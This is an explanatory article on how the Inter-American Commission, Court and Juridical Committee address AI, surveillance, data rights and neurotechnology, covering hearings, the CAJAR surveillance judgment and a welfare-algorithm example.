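# The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and regional AI governance in the Americas

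## The Inter-American Commission and its work on artificial intelligence

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (the Commission, or IACHR) monitors how governments in the Americas treat the people under their authority. It is part of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional intergovernmental organisation. The Commission cannot write binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), but it can hold hearings, publish reports and take up complaints. Since 2025 it has used the first two of these powers to address AI.

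The OAS General Assembly elects the Commission's seven members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of their countries. The Commission receives petitions from people who allege that a state has violated their rights. If it finds a violation and the state does not comply with its recommendations, the Commission can send the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose seven judges sit in San José, Costa Rica. The Court's judgments bind the states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, a group of eleven jurists based in Rio de Janeiro, advises the OAS on legal questions and drafts principles, including some on neurotechnology and AI, but does not hear cases.

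The Court applies the American Convention on Human Rights (1969). Every Spanish- or Portuguese-speaking state in the Americas except Cuba has ratified it at some point, as have Haiti, Suriname and a few English-speaking Caribbean states. Trinidad and Tobago and Venezuela later withdrew, and Venezuela's return is disputed. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and Canada has done neither. The Commission instead applies the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man (1948) to those two countries, and complaints against them cannot go on to the Court.

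Much of the regional work on AI is soft law, meaning declarations, principles and guides that do not bind states, though judges may cite them and legislatures may copy them. Conventionality control has more force. In *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), a case about an amnesty law, the Court held that national judges must check domestic law against the American Convention and the Court's own case law, and it later extended this duty to other officials. If a police force's rules on facial recognition comply with national law but conflict with the Court's reading of the right to privacy, a judge in a state that has ratified the Convention must use whatever powers the national system gives her to make the Convention prevail. Since 2023, the Court has also recognized a separate right to informational self-determination (a person's right to know and control what data others hold about them).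 A Commission report does not bind national judges in this way unless the Court adopts its reasoning.

### The hearing of March 2025

The Commission held a regional hearing on "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" on its own initiative on 7 March 2025, during its 192nd session. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights organisation, attended as an observer. Its account, *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, names Commissioners Stuardo Ralón, Carlos Bernal and Gloria de Mees as participants, along with Pedro Vaca, then head of the Commission's Office of the Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression (RELE, from its Spanish initials).

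Speakers worried about opaque systems and biased decisions. TEDIC reports that participants favoured strengthening states' existing laws on data protection, cybersecurity and transparency over writing entirely new ones, and that they saw ethical guidelines as useful but no substitute for law. This approach requires a law to strengthen, and by TEDIC's own account Paraguay had no comprehensive law on personal data at the time.

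The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, and the Mexico and Central America office of ARTICLE 19, which works on freedom of expression, made a written submission to the Commission. The submission, *Aportación técnica en el marco de la audiencia temática regional*, drew on a study of public-sector algorithms in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. None of the five countries had a central register of the AI systems its administration used. Confidentiality agreements often covered the contracts, and the researchers found no clear standards for making the algorithms explainable to the public. Someone who loses a benefit under these conditions may never learn that software contributed to the decision, let alone be able to challenge it.

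After the hearing, the Commission asked civil society for recommendations, and seventeen organisations sent a joint set, mostly addressed to the Commission itself. They wanted the Commission to turn general human-rights duties into usable standards for each stage of an AI system's life, to train public servants, and to make states publish information about the systems they pilot, run or withdraw. They suggested starting from United Nations documents, which already call for impact assessments, independent audits, a way to appeal, and bans on the riskiest uses. Among threats to privacy, they singled out profiling, facial recognition, the prediction of behaviour and crime, and the scoring of individuals. They also asked the Commission to advise the OAS on its separate drafts about data and AI governance.

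This programme is much more ambitious than tightening existing statutes, and the Commission has not adopted it as a whole. Outside groups have tried to supply parts of it. EFF, for instance, derived a framework from inter-American case law and documents for governments that want to use AI or automated decision-making.

### Digital surveillance

The Commission created RELE in 1997 to protect and promote freedom of expression across the OAS member states, according to the International Justice Resource Center's *Special Rapporteurship for Freedom of Expression*. RELE's first large contribution after the hearing was a thematic report, IACHR's *The Impact of Digital Surveillance on Freedom of Expression in the Americas* (2025), which covers surveillance technology generally, including AI. RELE examined how governments use the technology and what law applies, and collected examples of good practice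 and obstacles to compliance, according to IACHR's announcement, *The Special Rapporteurship publishes its thematic report*.

EFF's *Tackling Arbitrary Digital Surveillance in the Americas* (2026) quotes RELE's conclusion that digital surveillance technologies have become "a systemic threat to human rights across the Americas". RELE found that practices international human-rights law used to treat as exceptional have become increasingly normal.

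The word "exceptional" is legally significant because inter-American law lets a state interfere with privacy or expression only if the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A warrant to intercept one suspect's phone can pass this test. Monitoring everyone's public posts in case something turns up is much harder to defend, because nobody has shown why any particular person's posts need watching. EFF's guide, based on RELE's findings and other inter-American standards, sets out the guarantees that states owe people under surveillance.

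Where AI enters is easier to see from CELE's *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026), which a freedom-of-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires sent to RELE the following year. In 2024 Argentina's security ministry authorised federal forces to carry out "preventive tasks" in cyberspace, and about a month later it set up a unit for AI applied to security. The unit's functions include:

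- patrolling public social networks, apps and websites;
- analysing camera footage in real time and looking for wanted people with facial recognition;
- running machine learning on past crime data to predict future crimes;
- watching social media for threats and possible disturbances.

Colombia's police bought an AI-based "cyberintelligence" system in 2021 from a company that had earlier sold the army a system used to spy illegally on journalists, human-rights defenders and politicians. That same year, some four years before the hearing, the police told the Commission they had done more than 21,000 hours of AI-assisted online patrolling during social protests.

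CELE also describes Mobile Fortify, an app that the US Department of Homeland Security has used since 2025. An officer photographs a face in the street, and the software turns the image into a biometric template, compares it with government databases, and returns candidates whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces more matches, faster, but more of them are wrong. Even a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly match 500 people out of 500,000. Facial recognition can also cause harm without making errors, because people who expect cameras to identify them may stay away from a demonstration.

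### The consultation on AI

In October 2025 the OAS rapporteur joined counterparts from the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in a declaration on AI and freedom of expression. One of its seven guiding principles is that freedom of opinion and expression must have a place in every stage of AI, from design and training to deployment, according to the summary in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Joint UN, OSCE, OAS, ACHPR Declaration on AI* (2025). Under the text on the OSCE website, investors, media and universities share responsibility for this with governments and companies. The declaration is soft law, and its principles are broad enough that few governments would object to them.

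RELE then announced a more region-specific report on how AI, including generative AI, affects human rights in the Americas. It invited written answers to a questionnaire by 2 March 2026. Companies, universities and civil society could all respond, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *IACHR, Call for information (freedom of expression)*. The topics included content moderation, deepfakes, the legal changes that states have introduced, and which public bodies use AI to make decisions about people.

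The report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and the office has changed hands. The IACHR (2020) had chosen Pedro Vaca for a three-year term starting on 6 October 2020, renewable once, so a second term would end in early October 2026. On 30 March, civil society groups wrote to all seven commissioners about the succession in OBSERVACOM's *Convocatoria para el cargo de Relator/a Especial para la Libertad de Expresión* (2026). A panel report on the American University website assessed the candidates on criteria including their independence and their knowledge of the inter-American system. The Commission chose one of them, the Chilean journalist Viviana Giacaman, to start on 1 December, as Vanguardia's *La CIDH elige a Viviana Giacaman nueva Relatora* (2026) reported on 27 October. It is unclear who ran the office in the eight weeks between the two terms. If the AI report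 is still in preparation, Giacaman will be responsible for finishing it.

The contrast between two of the answers illustrates what that job involves. One came from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation. *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026) describes what the government hoped to gain from each state system and what researchers found.

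Brazil's emergency aid programme during the COVID-19 pandemic is the largest of their cases. It reached 67.8 million people quickly because a state technology company selected recipients automatically by cross-checking government databases. No human supervised the allocation, and people who were wrongly excluded had to go to court because there was no administrative appeal. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means, which shut out Indigenous and quilombola communities (descendants of people who escaped slavery) in areas with poor mobile coverage. Speed mattered in April 2020, and the automation that made the programme fast also caused the exclusions, so it is hard to call the programme a simple failure.

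In other cases, it is hard to find out what a system does. Colombia's public prosecutor uses IBM software called Fiscal Watson to link criminal complaints with similar features. Mantilla and Camacho report that outsiders do not know exactly which data sources it indexes, mainly because of IBM's intellectual property, and that nobody publishes figures on how well it works. Brazil's national employment service uses a system that profiles job seekers and matches them to vacancies, and they cannot contest the profile or the match. The submission raises fewer concerns about PretorIA, which helps Colombia's Constitutional Court sort through petitions for the protection of fundamental rights and has no power to decide cases. The researchers found no likely harm to privacy, but they criticized the court for explaining the system too little.

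CELE is concerned instead that regulators will attribute to the technology effects that depend on who uses it and why. For example, a newsroom editor can use an AI system for routine reports so that journalists have time to investigate, or can dismiss the journalists and use the same system to publish worse copy. CELE describes the belief that the technology itself determines such outcomes as technological determinism. It adds that it is too early to assess AI's impacts because the technology, its regulation and its business models are all still changing.

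It therefore recommends checking what existing law covers before proposing a new law. Electoral law already deals with electoral manipulation, and most countries already punish fraud and impersonation. Sexual deepfakes can fall under rules on gender-based violence, honour or privacy. CELE is especially wary of "information integrity", a phrase that RELE's own questionnaire used. It argues that the phrase is not a recognised category in international law and would give governments a loose standard of truthfulness with which to silence critics. The concern is practical because so much legislation is under consideration. CELE has counted 194 AI bills and one enacted law in ten of the twelve Latin American countries it follows.

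The two answers conflict less than their slogans suggest. CELE's caution is mostly about generative tools and public speech. On state surveillance, it wants human-rights assessments before, during and after a government adopts a system, which is close to what Derechos Digitales and its allies asked of the Commission in 2025. It also criticises risk-based AI laws for leaving companies to identify and manage the risks themselves without proper safeguards, and asks for specific human-rights obligations instead.

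On timing, though, Derechos Digitales has the stronger argument about public administration, where people had already lost emergency aid in 2020. CELE's argument that it is "too early" is reasonable for the effect of image generators on artistic diversity. But even for generative AI, that argument holds only for a limited time, and CELE does not say what evidence would be enough.

### Chatbots before the Commission

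Generative AI came up again on 4 August 2026, when the Commission heard digital-rights organisations on digital platforms and the case for holding them legally liable. Tiffany Gillis-Brown, a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, testified that general-purpose chatbots use emotionally manipulative language and addictive design features, which encourage excessive use and dependence. Gillis-Brown called AI products a significant public health concern (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026). Gillis-Brown also argued that a system violates human rights when it can measurably change what a person believes about their own reality, and tied this claim to Article 13 of the American Convention, which protects freedom of thought and expression.

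CELE's objection applies only weakly here. Gillis-Brown criticised design choices made to keep people using a product, not AI as such, and a regulator can examine those choices without a theory of what AI will do to society. The limited evidence is a bigger problem. The organisation's account of the testimony refers to cases it has seen but cites no studies, so it does not establish how common such harm is or how much of it the design causes.

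Article 13 creates duties for states, so a petition to the Commission cannot name a chatbot company as the violator. Many of the best-known chatbots come from companies in the United States, which has not ratified the Convention. A user in Mexico or Brazil would have to argue that their own government failed to protect them from a foreign product. Inter-American law allows that argument, but the user would have to explain what a government owes people when a company harms them.

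### Companies that supply the state

In 2019 the Commission's Office of the Special Rapporteur on Economic, Social, Cultural and Environmental Rights (REDESCA) produced *Business and Human Rights: Inter-American Standards*. The report applies to business a principle from *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for an act it did not commit if it lacked due diligence in preventing the violation or responding to it. The report identifies four state duties: to prevent abuses, to regulate companies, to supervise them, and to investigate violations and provide remedies. It discusses information and communication technology companies separately because they handle so much private data and public speech.

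The report is soft law, but the treaty duties behind it are binding. In *Ximenes Lopes v. Brazil* (2006) the Court found Brazil responsible for the death of a patient in a private psychiatric clinic that worked within the public health system. A state therefore remains responsible for a public function when it hires a company to perform it.

In the Mexican state of Guanajuato, the education department runs an early-warning system called SATPE in cooperation with the World Bank and with the participation of Microsoft, the US aid agency USAID and the private company Nutanix. SATPE ranks pupils by their risk of dropping out, and schools are supposed to step in to keep them enrolled. Mantilla and Camacho report that it made school staff more aware of the problem but did not reduce the number of dropouts. The privacy notice for families describes data use in general terms, with no provisions specific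 to SATPE and no explicit safeguard against discriminatory or secondary uses.

Prevention starts before the ministry signs the contract. The ministry would have to ask what data the score needs, whether it works equally well for poor, rural and Indigenous pupils, and what happens to a child once teachers see them as a likely dropout. It should require the firm to run its own checks and hand over the results. It must also be prepared not to buy the system. A system that intrudes on children's privacy without keeping them in school fails the test of necessity, even if its predictions are accurate.

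Regulation puts the rules in law, so they do not depend on the goodwill of whoever signs the contract. The law should say which data the firm may use and for how long, forbid the firm to reuse the data for other products, and give families the right to know that a score exists and to have a person review it. A privacy notice like Guanajuato's falls well short of this.

To supervise the firm, the ministry needs to be able to inspect the system after it has gone live, and procurement often fails to secure this. If the supplier can refuse access on grounds of trade secrecy, as in effect happens with Fiscal Watson, the state cannot supervise the system it has bought. The contract therefore has to guarantee access for auditors from the start. Somebody in the ministry also has to check whether the scores still predict anything and whether the schools act on them as the designers intended.

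The last duty arises when a pupil suffers harm, for example because a school used a high-risk score to steer her out of an academic track. The state must investigate, correct the record, compensate her, and penalise the firm if it broke the rules. Without an ordinary complaints procedure, only people with the time and help to go to court get their case heard, as happened with Brazil's emergency aid.

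If the national remedies fail, the pupil's family can petition the Commission against Mexico, but not against the software company. Mexico has ratified the Convention and accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the case could end in a binding judgment. The same complaint about a school board in Ontario or Texas could lead only to recommendations from the Commission.

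## The Inter-American Court on privacy, expression and personal data

The American Convention does not mention software, so a complaint about an AI system has to rely on general rights, mainly those to private life (Article 11) and expression (Article 13), and on the Court's rulings on telephone taps, government files and a television channel.

### What Articles 11 and 13 protect

Article 11 prohibits "arbitrary or abusive interference" with a person's private life, family, home or correspondence, and entitles everyone to legal protection against it. As EFF explains in its 2026 surveillance guide, the Court reads this broadly to cover metadata (the record of who contacted whom, and when) as well as the words people exchange. It also covers a person's freedom to decide how much others may know about them.

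Article 13 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. It bars prior censorship, but a state may hold people liable for what they have published, under a clear law and for a short list of reasons. The only exception to this ban lets a state censor public entertainments to control children's access to them. Article 13 also bars indirect restrictions, such as the abuse of government or private controls over newsprint, radio frequencies or broadcasting equipment.

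*Ivcher Bronstein v. Peru* (2001) shows how an indirect restriction works. A Peruvian television channel had aired a programme about torture and corruption in the intelligence services. According to OAS's *Freedom of Expression*, the government then revoked the citizenship of the channel's majority shareholder, a naturalised Peruvian, and took away his control of his shares. The Court held that this violated his freedom of expression and ordered Peru to restore his rights.

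The reference to private controls matters for online platforms. The Court interpreted it in OC-5/85, a 1985 advisory opinion (an answer to a legal question, given without a dispute between parties) about the compulsory licensing of journalists. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Inter American System of Human Rights* calls that opinion the cornerstone of the region's law on expression. The Court said that a state can breach the Convention by failing to prevent private controls from restricting speech. On that reading, a law requiring platforms to run every post through an AI filter before publication would look like prior censorship, whoever operated the filter. A platform that chooses to filter posts is a harder case, because one would have to show what the government should have done about it.

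### The test for a lawful restriction

Neither right is absolute. A state may restrict them if it passes what lawyers call the three-part test.

The restriction needs a basis in law. In Advisory Opinion OC-6/86 (1986), the Court held that "laws" means general rules passed by an elected legislature, so a minister's order is not enough. The ministry decisions behind Argentina's online patrols can therefore justify interfering with private life only if a statute already clearly grants that power.

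The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, such as national security, public order or the rights of others. The Court distrusts vague appeals to these aims. EFF notes that a government invoking national security must identify a specific threat, for example to the country's territory or political independence.

Lastly, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It must be capable of achieving the aim, there must be no equally effective measure that does less harm, and its harm must not outweigh its benefit.

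### Three earlier cases

*Claude Reyes v. Chile* (2006) arose after three people asked Chile's foreign investment committee for information about a large forestry project. The committee handed over part of it and withheld the rest without giving reasons. The Court held that Article 13 includes a right to request information the state holds, and that the state must either provide it or explain its refusal. The same reasoning would apply to a request for a ministry's contract to buy an algorithm.

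*Tristán Donoso v. Panama* (2009) concerned a lawyer whose telephone conversation had been recorded. Panama's attorney general shared the recording with church officials and the bar association's leaders. The Court did not find it proven that the state had made the recording, but it held that disclosing it violated the lawyer's private life. A state can therefore be responsible for disclosing private data even without proof that it collected them. The Court also held that Panama had violated the lawyer's freedom of expression by convicting him for accusing the attorney general of ordering the recording.

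In *Escher v. Brazil* (2009), a judge let the military police tap the telephones of two rural workers' organisations without giving reasons for the order, and parts of the recordings reached national television. The Court found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of association. It held that Article 11 protects the content of calls and also data about them, such as their destination, time and duration. Much automated profiling uses such data.

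### The surveillance of the Lawyers' Collective

The Court went much further in *Members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective v. Colombia* (2023). The Collective, known by its Spanish initials, CAJAR, is a human-rights organisation that has had legal status in Colombia since 1980. According to the Court's official summary, *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” Vs. Colombia* (2023), the armed forces, the police and a civilian intelligence agency called the DAS compiled records on CAJAR's members during the 1990s.

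Between March 2003 and October 2005 a special DAS group, G3, gathered private information about opponents of the government to neutralise their activities. Its agents followed members of the Collective and intercepted their telephone calls, emails, faxes and letters. They photographed homes, offices and relatives, and monitored the cases the Collective was bringing before the inter-American system. The DAS files recorded finances, travel, daily routines and personal weaknesses, and some contained psychological profiles that described a person's moods and relationships.

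State agencies gave some of this information to paramilitary groups. In May 2005 one of the lawyers, Soraya Gutiérrez Argüello, received a parcel at home containing a burned and dismembered doll and a note about her family. The Court concluded that DAS officials had at least planned the threat. Several members of the Collective left the country.

The Court found violations of fourteen rights, including life, personal integrity, private life, expression, association and the rights of the child. It also recognised a right to defend human rights.

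Colombia failed every part of the test on private life. Until 2013 it had no statute on intelligence work, and the DAS operated under presidential decrees. The surveillance served political ends, and agents intercepted communications without a judge's permission. The Court also found a violation of freedom of expression, because people who reasonably fear that the state is listening no longer communicate freely.

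Members of the Collective said that surveillance had continued after the 2013 statute, and Colombian prosecutors confirmed this in an investigation that began in 2020. When the Court asked for information about the investigation, Colombia refused, citing secrecy. The Court held that the refusal could count only against the state, and treated the later surveillance as arbitrary too. A government that refused to show the Court how an algorithm worked would risk the same result.

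### Informational self-determination as a separate right

The Court dealt separately with access to the files. Members of the Collective had repeatedly asked to see them, but the authorities had refused, ignored the requests or allowed only limited access that gave members no way to correct entries.

In the full judgment, the Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos began with existing standards on data protection. They included European Union law, United Nations guidance on intelligence services and the privacy principles of the Inter-American Juridical Committee. From these it drew five entitlements for anyone whose data appear in public files:

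- to know what data the state holds, where they came from, what it uses them for, how long it will keep them and with whom it shares them;
- to have inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data corrected;
- to have data deleted if the state collected them unlawfully or no longer has a reason to keep them, provided that deletion does not harm other rights;
- to object to processing that causes harm because of the person's particular situation, or in other cases that the law specifies;
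- where possible, to receive the data in a machine-readable format and have them transferred.

The Court held that these entitlements together form an autonomous human right, each part of which has a basis in the Convention. Article 11 protects people from interference with their private lives. Article 13, as interpreted in *Claude Reyes*, lets them ask the state for information. Article 25 gives them access to a court if the state refuses. The Juridical Committee's principles are soft law, but part of their content now has the authority of a judgment, which national judges in other countries must take into account through conventionality control.

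The right covers personal data held by any public body, from welfare offices to intelligence agencies. The Court added that it also applies to private databases. Mendoza Iserte and Remolina Angarita's *In a Landmark Judgment, The Inter-American Court of Human Rights* quotes the Court as saying that it will not examine this point in detail. It is therefore unsettled what a person can demand from a company that trains AI models on their data.

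### What intelligence agencies may collect and withhold

The Court did not question the need for intelligence services. Uprimny Yepes, an expert witness in the case, calls their work necessary for democracies but risky for rights because it is secret, in *Intelligence activities, privacy, and habeas data*. Ortegón Osorio, the Collective's vice-president and one of the victims, also reads the judgment as accepting the need for intelligence work.

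The agencies may collect personal data without consent, but a public statute must specify why they may keep files, what kinds of data the files may contain, and how officials may use, check and delete them. They may not compile files on people solely because of their race, religion or political opinions. They must periodically review whether they still need the data, and an independent institution must be able to order deletion.

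The Court also held that agencies may use data only in line with the purpose for which they collected them. This could become one of the most important constraints on AI, because an agency that wanted to train a model on all its old files would have to show that the training fits the original purposes. Perhaps it should already have deleted some of those files.

An agency can refuse a person access to their own data, but not merely because it is an intelligence agency. The law must define narrow categories of secret information. The Court accepted, for example, current defence plans and information that a foreign government has supplied in confidence. The refusal must also pass the proportionality test, which will often mean releasing part of a file. The agency must give full reasons, and a judge must be able to examine the withheld material.

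Secrecy must also have a time limit. The judgment compares national limits, which vary widely. Colombia's statute allows 30 years with a possible extension of 15, while Guatemala's allows seven with an extension of up to five. If investigators suspect members of an agency of a crime, that agency cannot be the only one to decide whether the evidence stays secret.

### What Colombia has to do

The Court ordered Colombia to pay compensation, offer psychological treatment, apologise publicly and continue the criminal investigations. It also ordered the state to sort through the old intelligence archives so that people can see the data about themselves and have it corrected or deleted.

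The Court also ordered measures that go beyond redress for the victims. Colombia must amend its 2013 intelligence statute and a 2017 decree on intelligence files, rewrite its intelligence manuals and train its officials. It must also adopt rules that let anyone with data in these files exercise the new right. The Court supervises compliance, but as Mendoza Iserte and Remolina Angarita point out, it lacks the enforcement powers of a national court and depends largely on diplomatic pressure, reputation and domestic institutions.

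The inter-American process is also slow. The Collective filed its petition in April 2001 and received the judgment on 18 March 2024, according to LRWC's *Interview with Reinaldo Villalba on the historic ruling*. A government could replace an AI system several times in 23 years. National courts and regulators that apply the standards early are likely to matter more to most people than a case before the Court in San José.

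### Does the new right add anything?

*A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, is the main scholarly assessment of the judgment. It traces the idea to the American scholar Alan Westin and to a 1983 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court about a census. The post supports the judgment because it lets people find out what information the state holds about them and challenge it, which gives them a practical means of resisting surveillance.

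It also reports that United Nations bodies have so far preferred to apply existing rights online rather than recognize new ones. They worry about "rights inflation", in which each new right makes rights in general count for less, and about the difficulty of getting states to agree. EJIL: Talk! responds that the Court derived the right from existing ones, much as lawyers earlier derived the right not to be forcibly disappeared from more general rights.

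The facts of the Colombian case suggest why people need a separate right to informational self-determination, even if everything in it was already in Articles 11, 13 and 25. The state violated private life when it gathered the data, and informational self-determination when it refused to let people see and correct them. Someone can therefore win on the second ground even if the state collected the data lawfully, as it usually does when a person fills in a form for a public service.

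AI exposes a more serious limit of the right. Judge Rodrigo Mudrovitsch warned in a separate opinion that AI would increase the power of surveillance agencies, for example through facial recognition and genetic databases. A post on EJIL: Talk! concludes that the right needs other digital and AI rights alongside it. A good argument for this is that the right only gives each person control over their own data. A model makes predictions about them from patterns in other people's data, and those patterns stay the same when one person corrects their record.

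### An algorithm that ranks welfare applicants

Suppose a ministry can afford a cash benefit for 100,000 households and receives 250,000 applications. It wants software to rank the applicants by need, using tax records, property registers and electricity consumption. If three poor families share one electricity meter, the software may treat them as a single household that uses a lot of power and rank them lower.

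*Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024) sets out EFF's framework for decisions like this and gives the selection of social-security recipients as an example.

Before using an algorithm, the ministry should start from the problem it wants to solve and ask whether it has adequate data. It may not, because informal workers hardly appear in tax records, and in that case it should not use an algorithm. If the data are good enough, it should carry out a human-rights impact assessment with affected groups and outside experts, and compare the software with alternatives such as hiring more caseworkers. Saving money cannot be the only reason to automate. Independent specialists should be able to inspect the source code and anonymised training data. The ministry should also run a small pilot with a control group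 before any national launch.

The Court's own holdings support the core of this. Processing personal data requires either a legal basis or free and informed consent, and consent is not free if refusing it has serious negative consequences. People who need the money to eat cannot freely refuse, so the ministry should rely on a statute. The three-part test also obliges the ministry to consider less intrusive methods. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara infer that a state can show it has met the test through the impact assessment, the code inspection and the pilot. These inferences are sensible, but the Court did not order any of these measures in the cases above. Nor did it adopt the framework's position that states should reject facial recognition and predictive policing altogether.

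While the system is in use, the ministry should tell applicants that software is ranking them and publish the system's purpose, supplier, cost and performance. It should offer a quick review by a person with the power to change the result. People without internet access need another way to apply and complain. Staff need training because they tend to trust a computer's output more than they should.

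Under the 2023 judgment, applicants can see the data behind their rank and have its errors corrected. The Court has also held that authorities must give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara infer that states should use only models whose results people can understand. This goes a step beyond the case law, because an official could in theory reconsider each file and write proper reasons without knowing how the model works. But with 250,000 applications, officials are more likely to approve the ranking as it stands, and then they have no reasons to give. For a benefit like this one, a published points formula may work well enough.

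The supplier may object that its model is a trade secret. In *Palamara Iribarne v. Chile* (2005), the Court protected an author's right to his own work under the right to property. According to the framework, however, the Convention protects human beings, not companies, and commercial interests cannot prevent people from understanding a decision about their rights. The first point is well founded because Article 1 defines a "person" as a human being. Deciding how much a supplier must disclose still requires balancing, especially if publishing the full formula would help applicants manipulate it.

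After the launch, the ministry should keep checking who receives the benefit, with separate figures by gender, ethnicity, disability and income. It should use complaints and court rulings to find faults that affect more than one applicant. Its regular assessments should include the option of abandoning the system. EFF notes that people and courts must still be able to examine past processing, so when the ministry deletes old data, it should keep a record of how it used them.

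Article 25 already requires a simple and prompt remedy, so a family wrongly refused must be able to challenge the decision in court. The duty to keep re-examining the whole system comes mainly from the framework, and it may matter more than that remedy in the case of the three families who share one meter. The judgment lets each family correct its own entry, but other households with shared meters will keep losing places until someone checks whether electricity consumption is a fair measure of need.

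## The Inter-American Juridical Committee on neurotechnology and AI

Some of the privacy standards that the Court used in its 2023 judgment came from the Inter-American Juridical Committee. The Committee has no power over states, so its influence depends on whether governments, legislatures and courts use what it writes. Its most detailed work related to AI is about devices that read or alter brain activity.

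### How the Committee works

Under the OAS Charter (*Carta de la Organización de los Estados Americanos*, OAS, 2023), the Committee advises the organisation, promotes the development of international law, and studies whether countries could make their laws more uniform. The General Assembly, the region's foreign ministers and the OAS councils can assign it studies, and it can choose its own. Its members serve four-year terms, and no two may have the same nationality. Together they represent all the OAS member states, so their texts are addressed to the United States and Canada, which have not ratified the American Convention, as much as to the countries that have.

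A member typically proposes a topic and, if the others agree, becomes its rapporteur, who does the research and drafting. The rapporteur may send governments a questionnaire or consult outside experts before bringing drafts to the Committee's sessions. The Committee can then adopt a declaration, a guide or a model law (a draft statute for legislatures to adapt) and send it to the General Assembly. All of these are soft law. The Assembly has asked the Committee to update a 2020 model law on access to public information. The update could help people who want to see a government's contracts for algorithms.

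Members have disagreed about how much the Committee should write without consulting governments. At a session in Lima in May 2022, during a debate on non-profit organisations, Mariana Salazar Albornoz expressed concern about studies whose provisions the Committee had not discussed with states. Consultation slows the work, but the Committee's non-binding texts depend on governments being willing to follow them.

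The Committee's work on data protection shows how influential such a text can become. In April 2021 it adopted the Updated Principles on Privacy and Personal Data Protection, which cover matters such as consent, security and people's access to their own data. They call for special care with sensitive data, whose misuse is especially likely to cause considerable harm. Salazar Albornoz (2022), in *El Comité Jurídico Interamericano ante los retos de la era digital*, counts the effect of new technology on privacy among the most significant challenges the digital era poses for international law. The General Assembly approved the principles in November 2021, which gave them governments' political support two years before the Court drew on them.

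### From a declaration to ten principles

The Inter-American Juridical Committee's *Declaración de Principios Interamericanos en Materia de Neurociencias, Neurotecnologías y Derechos Humanos* (2023) defines neurotechnology as any mechanism that can be used to observe or modify brain activity. The definition includes implants, electrical and magnetic stimulation, brain-computer interfaces (which pass information between a device and the nervous system), and scanners that work from outside the skull. Doctors hope to use such devices to restore movement and treat diseases such as Parkinson's.

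The meaning of neural data, also called neurodata, is less clear because the Committee gives two definitions. Its notes on the first principle cover data from the activity of a person's nervous system, while its notes on the third refer only to signals from the brain. Data from a wristband that picks up nerve signals on their way to the hand would fall under the first definition but perhaps not the second, so a legislature that copies the text will have to choose between them.

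The Committee began its work on neurotechnology in August 2021 with a declaration on the legal challenges the technology poses for the Americas. It then consulted nine experts, including the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, a leading advocate of new rights to protect the brain. Ramiro Orias Arredondo, the Bolivian member who served as rapporteur, presented fifteen draft principles in 2022. Ecuador and Panama sent comments in January 2023, and the Committee added many of their suggestions to its notes.

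All ten members present approved the final text on 9 March 2023. The eleventh member, Stephen Larson of the United States, could not travel to Brazil for the session. The US mission to the OAS had sent its views on a draft a week before the vote, and the Committee cites them in a footnote to its statement that the principles are not binding.

The final version is weaker than the draft in several places. In *Informe de avance*, Orias Arredondo (2022) proposed that states prohibit malicious neurotechnologies and set criteria, based on the risk to human rights, for banning others. The heading of that draft principle also mentioned moratoria. In the final text, the Committee prohibits certain uses but does not ask states to ban any class of device. It also replaced "must" in many places with phrases such as "shall seek to", which let governments do less.

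### What the principles protect

**Identity and autonomy.** Principle 1 treats neural activity as part of a person's identity and privacy, and calls for each person to keep control over their own identity. Principle 7 protects "neurocognitive integrity", the physical and psychological basis of a person's mental life, from attacks on a brain implant and from stimulation that harms the person directly. A manufacturer may not use a contract to exclude its liability for such harm.

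Principle 7 also prohibits forced use and use as torture. The Committee relies here on the Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture, which defines torture to include methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish their capacities, even if they cause no pain. That treaty is binding on the states that have ratified it, although the Committee's principles are not.

In its notes, the Committee also says that prosecutors, courts, police and prisons should not order or promote the use of neurotechnology. The rule is clear but probably too broad. Because the definition of neurotechnology includes brain scans, the rule could stop a judge from ordering a scan that a defendant's own lawyers had requested.

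Principle 3 classifies neural data as highly sensitive personal data. Anyone who holds it must take stronger security measures and limit the use of decoding techniques that could identify someone, especially when sharing a dataset.

AI's most direct role is to find patterns in the electrical signals that a sensor records. The Committee notes that AI can decode this information to a limited degree and correlate it with personality traits, and that others could use the results for purposes unrelated to medicine or research. For example, the maker of a headset sold to improve concentration might obtain a psychological profile of the buyer.

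The Committee also calls brain activity the most reliable form of biometric identification, without citing a study. This is doubtful because recordings of the same person vary with tiredness, the task and the position of the sensors. The case for protecting the data does not depend on this claim, since a recording can reveal something about a person's health even if it cannot identify them.

Principle 4 requires free, informed, express and specific consent for collecting information from the brain, and people can withdraw it at any time. The Committee adds in its notes that consent should be given in writing, after an explanation in simple language, and that deleting the information must be easy and free of charge. If a person is unable to consent, someone whom the law recognises may consent for them.

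Principle 4 is stricter than the Court's general rule on personal data, under which a state may rely on a statute instead of consent. For example, if a transport ministry wanted to require bus drivers to wear headbands that detect fatigue, the Court's approach would let it try to justify a law as necessary and proportionate for road safety, while Principle 4 would require each driver's free consent.

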